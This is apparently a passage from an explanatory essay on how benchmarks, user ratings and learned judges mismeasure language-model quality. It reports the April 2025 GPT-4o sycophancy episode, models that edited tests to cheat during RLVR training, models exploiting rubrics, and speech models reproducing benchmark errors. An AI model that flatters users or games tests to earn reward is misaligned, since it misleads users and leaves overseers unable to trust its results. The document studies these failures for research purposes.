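s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Here, s is a model's new score, M is the number of questions, and each x is the mark for one question, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the same loss that developers use to fit reward models, but the program compares whole models instead of single answers.

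Suppose model A gets questions 1 and 2 right, model B gets only question 3 right, and people prefer B. With equal weights of 1, A outscores B 2 to 1 and the loss is 1.31. If the program changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 1.0, B outscores A 1.0 to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.55. The formula also allows negative weights, so a right answer can lower a model's score.

The researchers learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. The names in brackets are the reward models that supplied the preferences.

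| Target | Pairs in the right order, equal weights | Pairs in the right order, new weights | Rank correlation, equal weights | Rank correlation, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 56% | 77% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 57% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48% | 62% | 0.04 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the benchmarks ranked pairs of large models correctly only slightly more often than chance. Reweighting helped a lot for three of the targets. For the GPT2 reward model, it did no better than using the single most relevant of the 52 tasks. The original scores had almost no link with that reward model's preferences, and Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs some initial positive link.

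In this study, reward models scored each language model's answers to the IFEval prompts, and those scores were used in place of human preferences. The results therefore show that marks on exam questions can predict the scores that some reward models give. A benchmark reweighted in this way could also inherit a reward model's bias towards long answers.

The method also needs data on about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of 20 or fewer models worked about as well as the full set, but the researchers found them by checking many groups against the test models and keeping the best. Part of these groups' success may therefore be luck, as with a company that enters 27 variants on Arena. The researchers couldn't identify good groups in advance from the models' families and generations. They also concede that anyone who already has a reliable preference ranking may not need a new benchmark.

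### One ranking for many people

A benchmark that predicted average preferences perfectly could still mislead someone with unusual tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) investigated how common this is. They found 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in a public set of Arena votes from 2023. They ranked the models using each person's votes alone and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

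Gârbacea and colleagues used two methods to compare each person's ranking of language models with the overall ranking. With Elo ratings, which change a little after each vote, the rank correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90 across individuals. With the Bradley–Terry model, it averaged only 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of people. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

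Much of this disagreement could be noise. The average person in the study had sent 59 prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in about six of that person's votes. By the rough formula used earlier for Arena, a rating after six votes has a standard error of 347/√6, or 142 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, then even someone whose tastes match the average exactly would have an expected correlation of only about

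100 / √(100² + 142²) = 0.58

The Elo figure of 0.43 is below this, so real differences in taste could explain some of the gap, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest. Ties would make it even smaller.

The near-zero Bradley–Terry figure is harder to believe. It comes from the same votes as the Elo figure, so people's tastes can't explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but more likely its ratings are unstable with so few votes. For example, a model that won all of a person's votes has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. Simulating voters who all share the average tastes, and giving them the same pairs of models, would show how low the correlations can fall without any differences in taste.

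People surely differ in which models they prefer. A programmer who wants terse answers with code may well prefer a different model from a novelist who wants rich vocabulary. But it takes many votes to establish even one person's preference between two models. Someone who chooses one over the other 60% of the time would need about 100 blind comparisons of the two to be reasonably sure that the preference was real.

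### Medical advice from a model

People may also prefer a model without getting better results from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured results directly in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had written the scenarios and supplied the correct answers.

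Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and both questions directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
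|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

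Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

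The comparison between 95% and 34% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so a model that listed five would have had more chances to be right. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. The gap there was smaller, with the models alone scoring 56% and people using them at most 44%.

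Existing tests did little to predict this. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model simulating patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and named the right conditions in different scenarios.

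The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Users' expertise probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggested diagnosis, although the two trials also differed in their cases and in what the control groups could use.

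### The same exam questions with a person in the middle

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a more direct comparison in *ChatBench*. They had people answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could ask the model anything and earned ten cents for each right answer. They collected 7,336 conversations, including those from pilot studies, and also tested each model alone 50 times per question.

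When the models could reply only with a letter, as in many standard tests, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using them. Letting the models write freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Changing a test's format can therefore make it a much better guide to users' results, even without including people in the test.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models to answer questions. It was 25 points when the models answered alone in free text, 9 points among people who went straight to the model, and 5 points among those who first tried each question themselves. Someone choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one could decide differently depending on which figure they saw.

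The accuracy of people using a model was also hard to predict on individual questions. Its correlation with the accuracy of the model working alone was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had differed only because of sampling noise.

Part of the explanation is that people put the question to the model almost word for word and submitted its answer in only 34% of conversations. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in just 36% of them. Often the person had asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number that the problem needed.

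The models still helped more than they hurt. Among people who first answered on their own, using a model corrected 54% of wrong answers and made 10% of right answers wrong. People also sometimes caught the models' mistakes, especially those of Llama, the weaker model, which is one reason it lost less of its score when people used it.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks run a model's code instead of comparing letters. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs tests on a model's solutions to 500 real problems from open-source software projects. But the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project.

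For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted.

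The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still an average of 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. With that gap, a benchmark score of 60% would correspond to about 36% from the maintainers. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

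Some of the rejected solutions passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, so test scores can rise without making code quality worse.

The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, since their own projects had already accepted them. Tests can also be too strict, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that some reject valid solutions. Of the 27 problems METR's maintainers checked, only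 one had a solution that failed the tests but that they would have accepted.

Models now score close to the maximum on this benchmark. Vals AI, an evaluation company that has now archived the test, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 97% to 98% of the problems that should take a person less than an hour. METR's review included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how many of these solutions a maintainer would accept.

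### Getting easy questions right every time

Average scores also don't show how often a model fails at simple tasks, which may matter more to someone who uses it all day than whether it can solve an olympiad problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

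The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

As with the reworded exam questions, part of this fall follows from arithmetic, but users still experience it. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, someone who asks it twenty such questions a day will see at least one silly mistake on nearly half of days, even though the model's score looks almost perfect.

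These error rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so people who use a model only for text would probably see fewer mistakes. Kelly and colleagues argue that inconsistency leaves people unsure where they can rely on a model, but they measured the models' answers, not people's trust.

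### When users approve of the wrong answer

Asking users what they think of each answer isn't enough to avoid all these problems, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows. On 25 April the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

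OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Willison, 2025, quoting OpenAI). OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A rating given straight after an answer can't record whether the answer helped the user later. For example, someone who says they have cured their insomnia with two glasses of wine at bedtime may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that congratulates them. They may not give one to a more useful reply, which warns that alcohol tends to disturb sleep later in the night. In both cases, they rate the reply before they next sleep. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a forum post that quotes its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

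OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model had seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of the good results with users. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, the user trial measured time spent and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. The trial therefore partly repeated the signal that training had just rewarded, which made it a poor way to discover that the signal was misleading.

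The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. Whatever the exact cause, users' immediate approval was a proxy, like a benchmark score, and OpenAI had over-optimised for it.

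### What complaint threads can show

User complaints revealed a fault in GPT-4o that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. They also led OpenAI to look for verbal tics in GPT-5.1, and its chief executive later agreed with complaints about GPT-5.2's writing. A thread full of complaints is good evidence that something has gone wrong for somebody, and it often contains examples that a researcher can test. Kelly and colleagues, for example, started from widely shared posts about models' silly mistakes, sorted the mistakes into types, and wrote new questions to measure them.

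A thread of complaints can't show how common a fault is. With 500 million weekly users, 5,000 complaints could mean that the fault affects 5 million people (1% of users) and one in a thousand of them posts, or that it affects 50,000 people (0.01%) and one in ten posts. A sudden jump in complaints after an update is more informative than the total, but news coverage can also cause a jump by encouraging people to post.

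Causes are no easier to identify from discussion threads. In a discussion of METR's findings, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (mustaphah, 2026), one programmer describes asking GPT-5.4 to simplify about 480 lines of working but confusing code and getting back more than 600. The programmer found the new version easier to follow but still too long. The story is believable and fits METR's finding that working code can still be verbose, but it describes one request to one model, and the instructions or the coding tool could have contributed as much as the training.

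A company could learn how common a problem is by asking a random sample of users, including people who would never post a complaint. It could learn whether an update caused the problem by randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one. OpenAI had users try the new GPT-4o before releasing it, but clicks and time spent were the wrong things to measure. OpenAI could also have asked those users a week later whether the model's advice had turned out to be good.

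## Testing and rewarding qualities that have no answer key

A developer who wants a model to write well can't rely on exam scores or users' clicks. Researchers are developing tests that show when a model has learned a benchmark's quirks, and training rewards for qualities that no program can check. Both have worked well in small experiments. But each new reward is still a proxy for quality, and models have already exploited several.

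### Catching a model that has learned the test

The most detailed evidence on detecting over-optimisation comes from speech recognition, where models are scored on how closely their text matches an official transcript. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* tested 11 open models at points where the recording doesn't support the transcript. A model that often matches the transcript at those points has probably learned something about the benchmark.

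VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament speeches, has many such points because its transcripts contain mistakes, such as regularly leaving out a clearly audible opening "thank you, Mr President". To find mistakes, the researchers had four models transcribe each clip and noted where all four contradicted the official transcript. They found 1,113 suspected mistakes this way. People had also checked part of the data, and their annotations confirmed 93% of the suspected mistakes in that part.

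The six best-scoring models got 5.4% to 5.8% of words wrong and reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes. Models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of them.

The researchers also silenced spoken numbers in recordings and checked whether the models transcribed them anyway. The best models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers in LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook recordings. Some numbers are easy to guess from context, so the comparison with new recordings matters more. Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of the silenced numbers in VoxPopuli but only 7.4% in new parliamentary speeches. For most of the other models, the difference was small.

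Another probe used pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", which sound the same and both appear in LibriSpeech's transcripts. The researchers calculated how often a model matched the transcript for each spelling and took the lower figure. A model that always writes "anyone" gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets at most 50%. Eight of the 11 models scored above 50%. This is weaker evidence of cheating than the other probes gave, because an old-fashioned sentence may be a fair clue to an old-fashioned spelling.

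The models could still detect the words they left out. Cohere's model omitted the opening courtesy every time it was given a full clip, but included it 94% of the time when given only that part. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip cut the share of mistakes it reproduced from 30% to 6%. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity linked to the behaviour and suppressed it in four models. Their transcripts then had 25% to 40% fewer errors when compared with a corrected version, but their benchmark scores got worse.

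The results on speeches from June 2026, recorded after the models' training, are less tidy.

| Model | Mistakes reproduced, benchmark | Mistakes reproduced, new speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30.4% | 12.2% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2.5% | 7.1% |

Cohere's model had apparently learned something specific to the benchmark. Phi-4 showed the same behaviour on speeches it can't have seen, so it may have learned how parliamentary transcribers usually edit. The new speeches contain different sentences, which could explain why some models' rates rose. The researchers don't know what caused the behaviour. Developers may have trained on leaked data or kept whichever version scored best.

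Two of these probes could work on text models. Suppose that 50 multiple-choice questions have wrong official answers, and that a model that has never seen the key would choose those answers 5% of the time. That model should match the key on two or three questions, so a model that matches it on 15 has probably learned the key. A researcher would first have to rule out misconceptions that the model shares with the test's author, perhaps by asking about the same facts in new questions. Instead of silencing a number, a researcher could delete a number that a word problem needs and check whether the model still gives the official answer.

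The spelling probe would be harder to adapt, because a text prompt often gives the model a good reason to use a particular format. Recordings also contain information about the speaker and the microphone, which gives speech models more clues to exploit. None of the probes would detect long-winded or confusing prose.

### What a withheld test can fix

The researchers recommend that developers report scores on private tests, which models can't memorise. One of their two examples comes from their own company, Hume AI, and Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*.

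Keeping a test private doesn't correct its scoring rule. The new parliamentary transcripts had the same kinds of mistakes as the old ones, including missing courtesies, so a secret test made from them would still reward a model for leaving out audible words. Outsiders would also find it harder to discover the mistakes. A secret multiple-choice test still wouldn't measure prose quality, and answer matching on secret questions would still accept a rambling answer. A company that can submit many versions to a private test can still pick the one with the luckiest score.

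Measuring how well an answer reads requires a human or automated judge. Hume AI's benchmark, which includes more than 780,000 ratings of computer-generated speech, uses human listeners to judge qualities such as naturalness and expressiveness. Ayllon and colleagues found that automated judges agreed with the listeners more closely when a question had a known answer, such as whether a voice had read out the right number. Agreement was less consistent on expressiveness, which has no answer key and so depends more on a judge.

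### Rewarding text that resembles human work

One way to avoid defining good writing is to collect examples of it and reward a model for producing something similar. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with RLVR in a method called VARL.

The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a checker marks each one right or wrong. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates the probability D that a person wrote the answer. The reward is

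R = c · D

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training on the model's latest correct answers and on human examples, so it can learn to recognise new habits as they develop.

If people produce a certain kind of text with frequency h and the model produces it with frequency m, the best possible discriminator gives it

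D = h / (h + m)

In the story-writing experiment, about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, but ordinary RLVR made more than half of the model's stories ominous. With h at 10% and m at 50%, D would be 0.17 for an ominous story and 0.64 for any other. Ominous stories would therefore get about a quarter of the reward that other stories get, and this penalty would vanish once the model wrote them as often as people do. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a discriminator could penalise a verbal habit for appearing too often, which might have stopped ChatGPT's goblins from spreading.

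Damani and colleagues tried VARL on three tasks with small models:

| Task | Result with VARL | Result with ordinary RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in short programs | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as a human programmer's | Similar accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch |
| Writing stories | Wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, but less varied stories |
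| Solving number puzzles when the model could edit the test | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% cheating | More than 96% cheating |

So VARL reduced accuracy little or not at all. In the bug-fixing task, models trained with ordinary RLVR rewrote too much despite an explicit instruction not to rewrite everything, so rewarding resemblance to human work limited the rewriting when a prompt hadn't. A KL penalty was much less effective. Even the strongest one the researchers tried left the stories less like human ones than VARL did, and it didn't stop the cheating. They explain that the penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

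The story results are the weakest. No program can check a story, so the "correctness" reward came from a Gemini model that compared each story with one written by a person. The 22% figure comes from another model, GPT-5.5, rather than from human readers.

When given whole stories, the discriminator also relied too heavily on their length, and the model's stories grew and shrank sharply during training. Damani and colleagues solved this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. But those descriptions leave out the story's sentences, so the discriminator can't assess how easy they are to read. VARL also rewards similarity to the human examples whether or not the examples are good, so if they are muddled, an answer may lose reward for being unusually clear.

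### Learning a marking scheme from experts

Another approach is to give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer. Someone has to choose the criteria, and language models do this poorly without help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-written computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements. The same two models, acting as judges, preferred the replacements to the published originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judges used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design, they preferred the replacements every time.

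Those rubrics were mostly long checklists of the paper's content. They rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper and penalised human authors for leaving things out on purpose.

The RL-XAR method searches for better rubrics. A language model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge uses it to mark both the expert's version and a model's. Another language model looks at the cases where the expert lost and revises the instructions to widen the expert's lead. In a trial with 13 papers, the expert's average score on papers held out from the search went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it in five rounds. The resulting rubrics gave credit for economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

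The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a medium-sized open model, to score well on such rubrics. In blind comparisons with the original model, they preferred the trained model's sections of their own papers by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These results are very unlikely to be luck, but the researchers had designed the method and may have recognised the kind of writing it produces. They also compared the trained model only with the original, so the votes don't show whether it matched the experts.

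Training helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the rubric score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where the human version scores 10. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to their training judge, which was too weak for the task.

They also found that the model had exploited the rubrics. They developed three sets of rubrics for paper sections, two for training and one kept for testing. The human version again scores 10.

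| Stage | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the model scored higher than the experts on the rubrics it was trained on. Its score on the second set fell sharply, and its score on the third didn't change. This comparison is a little harsh because the second set was designed to target flaws that remained after the first round. But the untrained model had scored 10.4 on the same criteria, so training had made it worse at them. More training fixed this and improved the score on the third set, which suggests some of the final gain was real.

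Story training also lengthened the model's sentences. They averaged 27 words, compared with 13 before training and 17 for the human authors. When the researchers added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation, the average fell to 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the change. Without a length limit, models also tended to write sections two or three times as long as the originals and to score higher for it, so the researchers gave every task a target length.

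### Adding one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of exploitation by changing the rubric during training. People write the criteria, such as whether a story has a clear plot. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. A story that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7 on that criterion.

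Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the four earlier ones gets 1/8.

The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on a single criterion. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. A fixed rubric with several criteria also failed to prevent over-optimisation. The reward climbed steadily, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve. Some stories became repetitive or contained stray words in other languages.

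Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the original Qwen3-4B and one from the version trained with the changing rubric. They preferred the trained version 70.5% of the time. This is the best human evidence for any of these methods because the annotators were professionals and made many comparisons.

The human evaluation doesn't show that changing the rubric was responsible, because the annotators didn't see stories from a model trained with a fixed rubric. The automated results suggest that comparing stories in pairs mattered more. On one story benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as judge, the model trained with a fixed rubric and separate scores beat the original model 57.5% of the time. Pairwise comparison alone raised this to 69.6%, and adding criteria gradually raised it to 73.9%. On health questions, where criteria are easier to check, most of the benefit came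 from adding criteria gradually.

The same judge could also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairs, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's stories (40.0 against 40.8). A developer using this judge could therefore report either a gain or a small loss, depending on the scoring method.

### How accurate a judge has to be

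All of these rewards contain errors, but a reward doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on a random share e of answers. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the advantage of being right is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

When 20% of rewards are wrong, a right answer still earns 0.6 more on average than a wrong one, so training still pushes the model in the right direction. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work consistent with this, in which random errors in up to 20% of coding test results lowered a model's score by only about one point.

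*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* tested real judge models, whose errors may not be random. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. For a question about insomnia, a rubric might give 5 points for suggesting a doctor if the problem lasts, 3 for advising against late coffee, and −4 for recommending alcohol. An answer that did all three would score (5 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 3), or 0.5. A cheap judge marked the answers during training, and three expensive models marked the finished models' answers.

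On average, training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge gave results within one point out of 100 of those from the best judge tested. Marking with Gemma cost 98.8% less than marking with the expensive models would have. An even cheaper judge came within about three points on average, but lost 6.2 points on one set of medical questions. One small model trained with a very weak judge ended up worse than before training.

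A judge's agreement with the expensive models didn't reliably predict how useful the judge would be in training. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had similar agreement scores on hard medical questions, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with Gemma as judge gave one of the best results, but a Qwen3 8B model trained with a copy of itself as judge ended up worse than before training.

A possible reason is that some errors are easier to exploit than others. For example, a judge might wrongly pass every answer that ends with a confident summary. It might misjudge only 20% of answers at first, but its error rate would rise as the model learned to earn more reward by adding such summaries. Agreement measured before training can't reveal this. Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether their models exploited the judges, although they did see answer lengths drift. The expensive models that marked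 the final answers may also share some of the cheap judges' biases.

The same uncertainty applies to judges trained on expert opinion. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters, and it agrees with human preferences 68% of the time. Some of the remaining 32% must be disagreement about taste, which may do little harm. If the rest comes from the judge consistently scoring one kind of story higher, a model trained with it could learn to write that kind every time.
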